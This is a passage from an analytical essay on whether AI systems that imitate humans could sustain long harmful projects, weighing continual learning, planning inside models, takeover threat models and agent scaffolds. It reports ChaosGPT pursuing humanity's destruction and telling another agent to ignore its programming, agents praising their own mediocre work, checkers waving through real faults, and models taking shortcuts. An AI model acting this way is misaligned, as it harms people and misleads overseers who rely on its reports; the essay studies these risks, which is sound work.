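Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer in the same way, but only on records of experts who had already mastered their tasks. It failed to explore or improve in most settings. Marks plausibly attributes this to the records, which contained no example of how to respond to a failure because the experts' attempts all succeeded.

Most writing about long projects resembles the experts' records. A mathematician publishes the proof and leaves out the eight months spent on an approach that did not work. A company's annual report describes only the strategy that survived. People do much of their deliberating in their heads, and few write down why they decided not to give up. The training text for an imitator therefore contains many finished products and relatively little of the conduct that led to them. This gap differs from the scarcity of long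 dialogues that Kang and colleagues described, because even a very long book can omit how its author came to write it.

People planning serious crimes have an extra reason to keep quiet. The public knows about Breivik's setbacks largely because police caught him alive and a court examined his account. His tract is very long but isn't a reliable record of what he did.

The argument is limited because some people do record their false starts in diaries, letters and laboratory notebooks, and software projects often preserve every change and the disagreements about it. Developers can also pay people to document long tasks as they work. The gap in the data is therefore a matter of degree and could be narrowed with money, whereas the obstacle Byrnes describes would remain even with perfect records. Whether an imitator can work out the missing deliberation from the finished product is a separate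 dispute. What happens when a copy lacks its demonstrator's knowledge is also part of the problem of copied policies on long plans.

### Writing what a model reads into its weights

If the problem is that nothing in the context window changes the weights, an obvious remedy is to train a system that turns context into weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a document once and produces a small set of extra weights for a frozen language model. These weights form a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter supplies two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin side of *B* and *A* is 8, the adapter adds about 65,000 numbers to the 16.8 million in *W*.

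The hypernetwork trained on 20 million texts, each with five questions and answers. It now absorbs a document in less than a second, and the model can then answer questions about it with nothing in its context window. It also retrieved single facts almost perfectly from texts up to four times as long as the base model could normally read.

*Internalizer* (2026) later applied the method to a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any earlier target. When given the correct preceding text at each step, the model with the adapter predicted the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9 percent of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without the adapter. The method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) beats earlier generators of this kind, but still does worse than a model with the document in its context. Each document gets its own adapter, so learning from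 many documents requires combining the results, which *Latent Merger* (2026) studies.

Byrnes thinks these are good ideas but does not count them as real continual learning, and the way *Doc-to-LoRA* works gives his view some support. It builds on context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in context. The adapter therefore preserves the model's own reading of the text. If the model could not understand a linear algebra textbook in its context window, an adapter made from the whole book would preserve that confusion.

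The result might be different if the model learned the book one chapter at a time. It could update its weights on the first chapter, read the second with the new weights, and so on, much as a student does. Byrnes's objection that the model reads every page with its starting weights would then no longer apply. The reported tests measure recall and question answering, not how far a model could get this way before errors accumulated.

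The worst-human bound may not hold for a system that begins as an imitator and then learns by some other process. Byrnes points out that such a system is not guaranteed to remain like the people it copied. He imagines an agent trained to copy Pac-Man players who were all kind to the ghosts. If the agent then keeps learning in order to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

### New concepts and the mathematics of 2026

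Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they can never scale to superintelligence. He takes no position on whether the leading models, which have had further training, owe their abilities mainly to imitation. He also leaves open whether developers could turn that further training into real continual learning, though he believes they could not.

In the discussion that followed, he said he thinks no kind of training, not even reinforcement learning, can teach a model with frozen weights to learn continually. He also expects language models to fail when a task depends on many interrelated concepts absent from their training data. As evidence, he said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, for all their achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frames.

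In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which a system might find by searching widely without much insight, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems.

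These results count against any version of the sceptical view that says frozen models can only rearrange familiar material in shallow ways. They are weaker evidence that such models can form new concepts, because mathematicians had stated the problems in terms already in the training data, and a proof can be new even if every idea in it has a precedent. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists made a related distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), when they accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solving them only a proxy for understanding. Byrnes's view would face a harder test if a model invented the basic definitions of a theory and then built on them for months without retraining.

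The results are even weaker evidence about imitators, because the models that produced them were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, since a proof checker can provide feedback on whether an attempt has succeeded. The results are relevant to Byrnes's wider claims about language models but barely affect his claim about pure imitation.

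### What this would mean for a harmful project

Byrnes's argument concerns only one of the four parts of sustained agency. Even if a frozen imitator could keep an aim, plan, and adapt using what it already knows, he would still say that it cannot develop a new kind of understanding. How much the argument matters for a harmful project therefore depends on how much learning the project requires.

A long criminal project may require less new learning from a model than from a person. Byrnes himself says that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he reckons would take a century of reading day and night, could do programming tasks that take other people eight hours, and do them without learning anything new. The same reasoning applies to crime. Breivik had to acquire knowledge that other people had already written down, and an imitator trained on enough text might start with much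 of it. Developers also train practical skills into models in advance because models do not pick them up at work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. A system with that extra training is no longer a pure imitator, but it has less to learn during a project.

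The harder part of Breivik's case is that he had to experiment when published instructions didn't work. That looks closer to trial and error with familiar ideas than to learning linear algebra from nothing, and he could have written much of what he found out in a notebook. Byrnes's argument gives only weak grounds for thinking a capable imitator would have got stuck there.

This view gives stronger grounds for expecting an imitator to fail when a project needs understanding that nobody has written down, or when months of results make sense together only to someone who has absorbed them all. Byrnes expects language models to do worst in such settings, and gives the example of a company's private code with many interacting peculiarities. An attempt at some harm beyond anything an individual has yet managed would be more likely to be a project of this kind. A frozen imitator would then stall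 partway unless someone retrained it or supplied the missing skill from outside.

Even if imitation doesn't copy the ability to learn, that wouldn't prevent a project that requires no new skill. Lubitz could already fly and Shipman could already practise medicine when they decided to kill, so a copy of either man at that point would not have needed to learn anything more to do it.

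## The view that a good imitation of a planner must itself plan

Byrnes's doubts are about learning. But for planning and the pursuit of goals, there is a strong case that a system cannot copy a planner's decisions well, at least in new situations, without doing much of the planning itself.

Suppose a system must predict an experienced taxi driver's routes in a city with 1,000 junctions. A table of memorised routes would need 999,000 entries, one for each pair of start and destination. A street map with distances, plus a procedure for finding the shortest path, takes only a few thousand numbers and a short program. The map also predicts what the driver will do when a bridge closes, which the table cannot. Training tends to favour simple explanations that cover many cases, so a system that sees enough journeys will probably end up with something like the map and the procedure, which it can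 then use to plan routes of its own.

### From copied decisions to a planning process

The AI researcher David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, applied this reasoning to human decisions in general. Those decisions come from a process that involves planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn a good approximation of that process when it learns to imitate them. Krueger worried that the approximation might be wrong in a dangerous way. A person may plan only so far ahead, and the system might infer a planning process without that limit.

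A planner with horizon *H* chooses the actions that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H} u(s_{t+k})\right]$$

where *s* is the state of the world at each step and *u* is how much the planner values it. Leaving out *H* makes the description slightly simpler, and in most everyday decisions it changes nothing. Someone who looks one year ahead and someone who looks forty years ahead both buy food and pay the rent. Their choices differ only when a distant gain requires a sacrifice now, as with a pension. A model that had seen few such choices could come out more persistent than the person it copied.

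Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He acknowledged that small errors in copying a person may be fairly harmless, and that builders could restrict their models to kinds that do not plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a January 2023 message, which Cohen and Hutter quote, that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning has the ability to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. Means-end reasoning is working out which actions lead to a desired result. His argument doesn't rely on any assumption about simplicity, and it is hard to deny for an imitator that copes with new problems. A recording of a chess player contains good moves without any ability to play, but it is useless against a new opponent.

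Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, went further and argued that predicting a writer is harder than being one. If a web page lists the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, its author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the page has to factor the product. A predictor also has to anticipate a writer's mistakes, which the writer makes without effort. Readers objected that we cannot infer from a task's difficulty how well any trained model will do it. Yudkowsky's examples still show that better text prediction can require more than human ability.

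They also suggest how a real model might fall short. People work on some texts for days, but the model has to predict each word in a single pass through its layers. It may produce text that only sounds like a plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more cautious than Yudkowsky about how capable a pure imitator would become, and sees no reason to expect it to exceed the abilities of the people it imitates. It would not have to exceed them to reach the worst-human bound.

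### Goals inferred from text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) argued that a language model infers some of a writer's goals without observing them directly, because what people write depends on what they believe and want. He claimed that models at the time sometimes formed rough, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affected the model's output in the way an author's state of mind affects her writing.

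Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without author labels. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98 percent of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, 89 percent of its output fitted that type.

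His other evidence includes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Both networks had learned to maintain an author's attitude through a short document, but neither had to work towards anything. The encyclopedia network also had no stable beliefs of its own, and could contradict itself from one article to the next. Andreas claims no more than this for real models, whose training documents are mostly coherent individually but often contradict each other. His argument is good evidence that a model can have a goal while producing text that expresses it, but gives much less reason to expect the goal to persist after the document ends.

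It also matters whose goal the planning serves. Christiano distinguishes two ways that planning and imitation can be related. In the first, a system plans because the people it copies plan. In the second, it has its own aim and imitates people because that serves the aim. He thought existing language models looked strongly like the first case, since it was much easier to get them to plan by having them imitate a human planner than by making a hard problem part of predicting human behaviour. He expected most real systems to be messier than either extreme.

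The second case would break the worst-human bound, because the system could stop imitating whenever that suited it. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would survive training. Another part of the network would have to work out what a person would do, and the agent's only useful job would be to approve the answer every time. A component that automatically approved every answer would do equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that this depends on how the network is built. For a copy of Breivik, the first case is enough, since the aim and the planning would both be his.

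### Planning found inside language models

Researchers can now look for planning in a model's internal activity. Anthropic had its model Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it had active features for "rabbit" and "habit" (a feature is a pattern of activity that stands for one concept). The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, it ended with "habit", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*.

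Claude is not a pure imitator, and one couplet is a small sample. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran a more systematic test on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that allow for it (backward planning).

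The simplest task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model has to select the noun before it can select between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the coming noun and changed their strength. When they switched these features off in cases the model had got right, it chose "an" less reliably. When they made the features five times stronger in cases it had got wrong, it did much better, whereas strengthening randomly chosen features did not help. So the planned noun helped determine the word before it.

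The same models planned much less over a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words had, so there was little sign that the models had planned backward from the rhyme.

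Most of these results come from models with instruction tuning, further training to follow requests. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base versions were slightly better at choosing "an". They did worse on a similar task that involved arithmetic. Training on text prediction alone can evidently produce the behaviour, at least over a distance of one word.

The results in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) are a reason to interpret such evidence cautiously. Ma and Rui studied couplets in three families of models at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 percent of its attempts. In the others, including one with 70 billion parameters, the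 information was present but had almost no effect, and the models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared a small base model with its instruction-tuned version on short programming tasks. They found 13 tasks on which the tuned version planned ahead and 11 on which it improvised. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the base model, because the researchers had chosen tasks that the tuned version could solve. In one of its failures, the base model had a right and a wrong plan active at once, and it produced the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the wrong one.

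Imitation can therefore produce planning, as Krueger and Yudkowsky expected, though the examples so far extend over a line of verse or a few lines of code. The plan for a fifteen-month project would not have to fit inside a model's hidden activity, because an imitator can write its plans down as people do. Good planning still depends on choosing early steps with the end in mind, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-word training may teach this poorly because the model always predicts from the real text. If it fails to write "an", it still gets the word from the text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning often does make a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may put more pressure on the model to plan.

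### What Cohen and Hutter deny and what they grant

Cohen and Hutter reject Krueger's and Yudkowsky's conclusions about extinction. Against Krueger, they argue that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning, which would involve seizing control of humanity to be sure of reaching the goal. No person in the training data has behaved like that, so predicting it would be an error that training would correct.

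The reply is a strong argument against planning without limits but a weaker one against a moderate error, because a model that looked ten years ahead where its demonstrator looked one would seldom make a noticeably bad prediction. Krueger has also suggested that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits people put on their planning. This would matter mainly if developers deployed the system after it had learned the first but not the second.

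Cohen and Hutter reply to Yudkowsky that an imitator has to simulate ordinary human means-end reasoning, which they describe as "a bit lazy, pretty high quality". They argue that it need not simulate a planner that uses every resource it can reach, because doing so would not help it predict people. They add that a subroutine can output a plan without carrying it out. For example, if a plan for manufacturing computers begins with certain emails, someone still has to send them.

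That is a good answer to the fear that a planning subroutine inside an imitator would pursue its own aims, but it doesn't help when the plan belongs to the person the system is imitating. An accurate imitator with an email account will send the emails if that person would.

Both replies are consistent with a good imitator planning about as well as people do. Cohen and Hutter can grant this because their argument is about human extinction, which they think would take abilities no person has. But the worst-human bound also covers massacres, which don't require such abilities, as Breivik's mediocre planning shows.

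Another of their arguments does limit what an imitator could do at this level. It concerns an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligent AI taking over the world. The human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story won't contain a plan that works, and neither will the imitation. Novelists and screenwriters also produce much of the writing in a killer's voice, and their plans only have to convince an audience. An imitator prompted to continue in that voice may copy the author instead of a murderer, and its plan might then fail outside the story. The argument is less reassuring about crimes that people have actually committed, since the training text may include accounts of how they did it.

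### If the copy is accurate, and if it is not

People sometimes argue that imitators are safe because they lack persistence and because they do nothing a person would not do. These two reasons are hard to reconcile. An imitator that stays accurate over years copies the persistence of the worst people along with their intentions. If it doesn't stay accurate, its likeness to people no longer rules out any behavior, so Cohen and Hutter's simple argument for safety, which depends on that likeness, no longer applies.

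Someone can accept that imitators are inaccurate and still argue that their errors usually lead to failure rather than organised harm. Organised harm requires many decisions that serve the same end, and unrelated errors rarely serve the same end. Suppose a copy of a harmless person errs in ten decisions, and each error independently has a one in 20 chance of serving a particular harmful aim. The chance that all ten serve it is about one in ten trillion. The copy is far more likely to lose track of its task or write nonsense.

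This answer holds when the errors are independent and the harm needs many steps. It fails when a single error affects all the decisions that follow. Krueger's missing horizon would be such an error, and so would a slightly wrong goal. The rest of the planning would work normally but be based on the mistake.

Missing restraint may be a more likely case. Some people plan revenge for weeks and then give it up, perhaps out of shame or because a friend talks them out of it. They may have written at length about the grievance and the plan, but nothing about giving it up. A copy that learned the planning well but not the restraint would be more dangerous than an accurate copy, because it would go further than the person did.

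The answer also fails when one wrong act can do great damage. Cohen and colleagues, who study imitators that learn while acting, note that a single mistake can lead to completely different events when the environment does not reset.

Accuracy also comes in degrees, so an imitator need not fall wholly on either side of the dilemma. An imitator that kept a killer's aim for two weeks and then drifted into something else could not complete a project as long as Breivik's, but it would have more than enough time to do what Lubitz did.

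### Accuracy over a word, a conversation and a life

Claims about good imitation often leave open how long the imitation has to stay good. Training measures accuracy over the next token, given the real text up to that point. In principle this covers everything longer, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

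A model that gave every token exactly the right probability would also reproduce whole conversations, and even whole lives, as far as people had written them down and they fit in its context window.

Real models have small errors, and an error too small to notice in the average can be decisive over a life. Take an invented diary of 200,000 tokens whose author is working on a long project. At 20 points he might give up, and each time he carries on. One model gives carrying on a probability of 0.95 at each of these points and another gives it 0.5, while their other predictions are identical. The second model incurs an extra penalty of about 0.64 at each point. Spread over the whole diary, that comes to about 0.00006 per token. But if each model writes the diary itself, the chances that the author is still at work after all 20 points are

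$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

A model that finishes the project in a third of its attempts receives nearly the same training penalty as one that almost never finishes it. If only one writer in a million resembles this author, averaging the penalty over all the training text makes the difference a million times smaller.

Accuracy in conversation is easier to check, since researchers can compare what models and people say. Kang and colleagues found base models almost indistinguishable from people, but only over a single turn. Their result fits either of the two diary models. To learn whether an imitator had copied someone's persistence, researchers would have to let it run for a long time on its own output and compare its conduct with that person's.

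The error can also make a model more persistent than the people it imitates. People abandon most of their long projects and seldom write about it, so a model could easily underestimate how often they give up. It would do nearly as well in training as an accurate model, but would then continue where almost everyone it learned from would have stopped.

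## The view that scaffolding or a human user supplies the missing persistence

A person working on a long project has to keep deciding not to give up. A model running inside a program does not, because the program can call it again whenever it stops. If these repeated calls are enough to keep a project going, it matters little whether the model has sustained agency of its own.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a very simple scaffold from early 2026, a loop that started a new model session as soon as the last one ended. Carlini's instructions told the model to keep going until the work was perfect, though he remarks that it had no choice because the loop ran forever. The model did end the loop once, by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it.

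A person can do the same job as the loop by coming back every day with the next question.

### How a scaffold works

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes scaffolding as software that a language model can use to improve its practical intelligence. Typical examples are memory, planning modules and verifiers that check the model's work. Many engineers call the whole arrangement a harness.

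Take an agent with the job of organising a street party. A file holds that goal. At each step the software shows the model the file, its notes so far and the latest news, perhaps that the council has replied. The model writes down what to do next, such as a message to a band. The software sends the message, adds the result to the notes and starts again. In symbols,

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid g,\, m_t,\, o_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t,\, a_t,\, o_{t+1})$$

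where *g* is the goal, *m* the notes, *o* the latest observation, *a* the action and π the policy of the frozen model. The function *f* updates the notes, often by asking the same model for a summary. The goal has no time index because nothing in the loop changes it. On day 400 the model reads the same sentence as on day 1.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, call such systems language agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant had a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals. Software recorded what the inhabitant observed, and the model scored these memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day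 canvassing, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a language model by itself can't form memories or carry out long-term plans, so they credit these abilities to the software around it.

### What each part supplies

The usual parts of a scaffold correspond fairly well to the four parts of sustained agency.

| Part of the scaffold | What it does | What it helps with | What it leaves to the model |
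|---|---|---|---|
| Goal file | Shows the model the same aim at every call | Keeping a goal | Acting on the aim as its author meant it |
| Task list | Splits the aim into steps and records progress | Planning | Choosing sound steps |
| Several agents | Lets some agents plan while others carry out steps | Planning | Taking on the hard steps |
| Checking step | Tests each result and sends failures back | Adapting | Finding another way |
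| Memory and summaries | Carries facts and lessons into later sessions | Learning | Writing useful notes and understanding them |

The goal file is easy to add and mostly works, although goal drift can occur even when the goal is visible to the agent. Checking the agent's work is harder. An engineer at Anthropic reported in 2026 that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is obviously mediocre. Making a separate checking agent sceptical was easier, but still took several rounds of adjustment. In early runs, the checker found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

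No scaffold yet supplies learning well. OpenAI's *Building Reliable Agents with Memory and Compaction* distinguishes compaction, which shortens a run's history so that the run can continue, from memory, which passes lessons from one run to later ones. Both produce text that a model with the same frozen weights has to interpret, so Byrnes's objection to notes applies to both. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves expect language agents to struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and Breivik's project required both.

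*Prosaic Continual Learning* expects notes to replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but says that real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. It also suggests that the context window has enough room for the notes. In its hypothetical example, a model has a million-token context window and keeps half of it free for current work. Writing 10,000 tokens of permanent notes a day would fill the other half in 50 days, while writing 1,000 a day would take 500 days, which is longer than Breivik's fifteen months.

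The essay also predicts that each new model will inherit the previous model's notes. A person who lacks the ability to finish a project has to develop that ability, but the owner of a scaffold can wait for a better model and give it the same files. The project then gets past the place where it was stuck, even though no model learned anything while working on it.

### From ChaosGPT to agents that run for weeks

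Loop programs such as Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and Voyager became popular in 2023. According to IFLScience, Auto-GPT's makers said it chained together a model's "thoughts" to achieve whatever goal the user set. Someone soon gave a destructive goal to a modified Auto-GPT running on GPT-3.5, which The Decoder describes in *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

ChaosGPT's goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It looked up weapons and tried to recruit other agents. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT's entire effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One agent it tried to recruit replied that it stood for peace. According to Futurism, ChaosGPT told that agent to ignore its programming, without success.

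ChaosGPT's failure suggests that a goal and a loop accomplish little when the underlying model can't plan or act competently. The failure is poor evidence about later systems, because models have improved enormously. It also doesn't show that ChaosGPT fell short of the worst human, since no human has achieved its goals either.

Carlini's project shows how much changed in three years. His loop ran 16 agents in parallel for two weeks, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Without internet access, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

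The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 and produced 140 million tokens, or about $10 and 70,000 tokens per session. No session had to last anywhere near two weeks, so this is close to a pure case of a long project made out of short pieces. Each session began with no memory of the others, so Carlini had the agents maintain progress files to help new sessions get oriented. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a running list of the approaches that had failed.

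However, Carlini did a lot to make it possible. He spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback that the agents could use to judge whether they were making progress, and he warns that the model will solve the wrong problem if the tests are imperfect. At one stage all 16 agents kept fixing the same fault and overwriting each other's changes. He got them moving again by letting them compare their work, piece by piece, with an existing compiler. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and he tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but did not fully succeed.

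A compiler suits a loop unusually well because the agents can test it thousands of times and a failed test harms nothing. Agents can run few such tests on a secret plan to hurt people, because there is no finished copy to compare it with and one failed attempt may alert the police.

Other developers report runs of similar length. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes work at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Hundreds of agents spent almost a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines, and in another run agents spent over three weeks converting Cursor's own code from one framework to another. Fortune (2026) called the results of such projects buggy, incomplete and expensive to produce. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days. The agents built a prototype operating system with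 drivers, windows and an installer, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

These accounts come mainly from the developers themselves, and the models they describe were trained with reinforcement learning. They are good evidence that scaffolds can keep work going for weeks, but weaker evidence about what a scaffold could do for a pure imitator.

### The same model with and without help

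The engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program that lets people make retro video games. In one run the model worked alone. In the other, a planning agent expanded the request into a list of 16 features, a second agent built them in stages, and a third tested the program and reported its faults to the second. Before each stage, the builder and the tester agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

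The model's solo version looked reasonable, but its central feature was broken because the characters did not respond to the controls. The scaffolded version worked, though a wall too high to jump blocked part of one level, and it cost over 20 times as much to produce. This is a single comparison, judged by the person who designed the scaffold. The lone model also did not get the same budget, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra spending.

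A bad scaffold can waste much of its agents' capacity. In Lin's first arrangement at Cursor, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. After Lin's team removed that bottleneck, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They made progress when some agents only planned, others only carried out tasks, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

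A comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports a comparison that changed only how models access a long text. Software stored the text outside the context window and let the models search it and call themselves on parts of it. Without retraining, the models did much better on tasks involving long texts. GPT-5 took several times longer, but its median cost hardly changed.

Changing the model while keeping the task the same can matter just as much. When Carlini tried the compiler project on Anthropic's earlier models, the first versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but could not compile any large real program. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused in long runs, whereas Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

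Newer models also supply some of the persistence that scaffolds used to provide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it neared what it believed was the limit of its context window, so engineers at Anthropic had their scaffold clear the window and start a new agent with a written handover. Opus 4.5 largely lost this habit, and Anthropic dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into stages, and the builder agent worked coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that scaffolds encode assumptions about what models can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date.

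The claim that the model's own agency hardly matters is therefore too strong. A scaffold can extend an hour of competent work into weeks, but only if the model can do that first hour. Even then, Lin's agents needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision. With a scaffold, an imitator mainly needs to stay on task for one session and leave the next one in a position to continue, which is much easier than copying the persistence of someone like Breivik.

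### Whether written goals are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agency from a scaffold is safer than agency from reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, a robot was supposed to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, but its trainers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent's owner can instead write "put the red bricks on the blue bricks" and rely on the model's common sense. The owner can also read the agent's goals and plans, and a less capable AI could check them automatically. A model with frozen weights could pursue a secret long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where the owner could read it.

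They put numbers on this, starting from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that humans permanently lose control, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI):

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

The factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then meet inputs that make them seek power, that they succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents lower the first and third very substantially and the second moderately. Dividing the first and third by ten and the second by two gives a risk of about 0.0005, which is 200 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Reducing the first and third by half and the second by a quarter gives about 0.019, which is about five times smaller than Carlsmith's. The size of the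 benefit therefore depends almost entirely on the reductions one assumes.

The argument is strongest for a pure imitator in a scaffold, because nothing in the imitator's training rewarded it for reaching goals. It is weaker for current models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that the model has no information that its outputs drive an agent, but Carlini's instructions told his model to break up the work and track what it was doing.

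Somebody also has to read the text. At three quarters of a word per token, the 140 million tokens from Carlini's run come to about 105 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 7,000 hours, or about three and a half working years, so in practice other models would have to do most of the reading.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explicitly leave out people who want to cause a catastrophe. Yum (2024) considers them in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, arguing that giving an agent a terrible goal in plain language is as easy as giving it a good one. Besides terrorists and criminals, Yum mentions mischievous teenagers, drunk people and well-meaning people who don't realise their goal is harmful. The technical barrier is low. The software engineer Addy Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that someone can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script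 and a data file.

Yum also thinks that language agents will probably do more harm than good overall. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious risk and that making AI easier to control may involve difficult trade-offs, but rejects Yum's conclusion. Yum weighs good uses of AI, such as cancer detection, against bad ones, such as surveillance. Kirk-Giannini replies that most of these would arrive with or without language agents, so we should compare the world with language agents to the world without them, and include the catastrophes from loss of control that these agents might prevent.

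That is a good reply to Yum's verdict, but it doesn't answer his narrower point, which is the one that matters for the worst-human bound. Readable goals protect an owner from an agent with different goals, but they don't protect the victims when the owner wrote the harmful goal.

### A person who supplies the years

Human users have long compensated for models' limited persistence. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says that earlier models could lose track over long stretches and needed reminding. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Kaji, who builds agents at the Japanese company Rakuten, recalls that one wrong assumption at the start could ruin a run of many hours unless a person checked in.

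The user's share of the work can now be very small. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, or four hours over the year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about planned parks and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The account dates from the month of the launch, so it doesn't show whether the business can last a year.

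A persistent user with a harmful aim doesn't need the model to be persistent. Breivik already had an aim that survived fifteen months of setbacks, and at first he mostly lacked skill. A model that helped for an hour at a time and remembered nothing afterwards could have supplied some of that skill. A proof that imitators lack sustained agency would therefore offer no protection against a user like him.

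Such people are rare, and most lone attackers plan crudely. A scaffold might matter more for those who have an intention but little patience. Normally a plan ends when the person behind it loses interest. An agent in a loop carries on until somebody stops it, so a person who started it in a rage would have to act to call it off. The scaffold therefore removes a protection that has helped limit the harm people do.

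Some of the protection remains, because software can do only part of the work. Someone still has to run the errands, and a person who has lost interest will not. A company that hosts the model also has a chance to notice a harmful project in every session, but not if the user runs the model on his own computer.

### The bound for the combined system

Cohen and Hutter base their safety argument on the fact that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people. Each output may be indistinguishable from a person's even if the system as a whole is not, because nothing trains the loop, the files and the thousand agents to behave like a person. The system could therefore do things no person does, such as assign tasks to a thousand copies of itself or work day and night for weeks without losing motivation.

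The scaffold can also combine people. Write $p_i(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the probability that person *i* takes the right step in the situation at time *t*. Then

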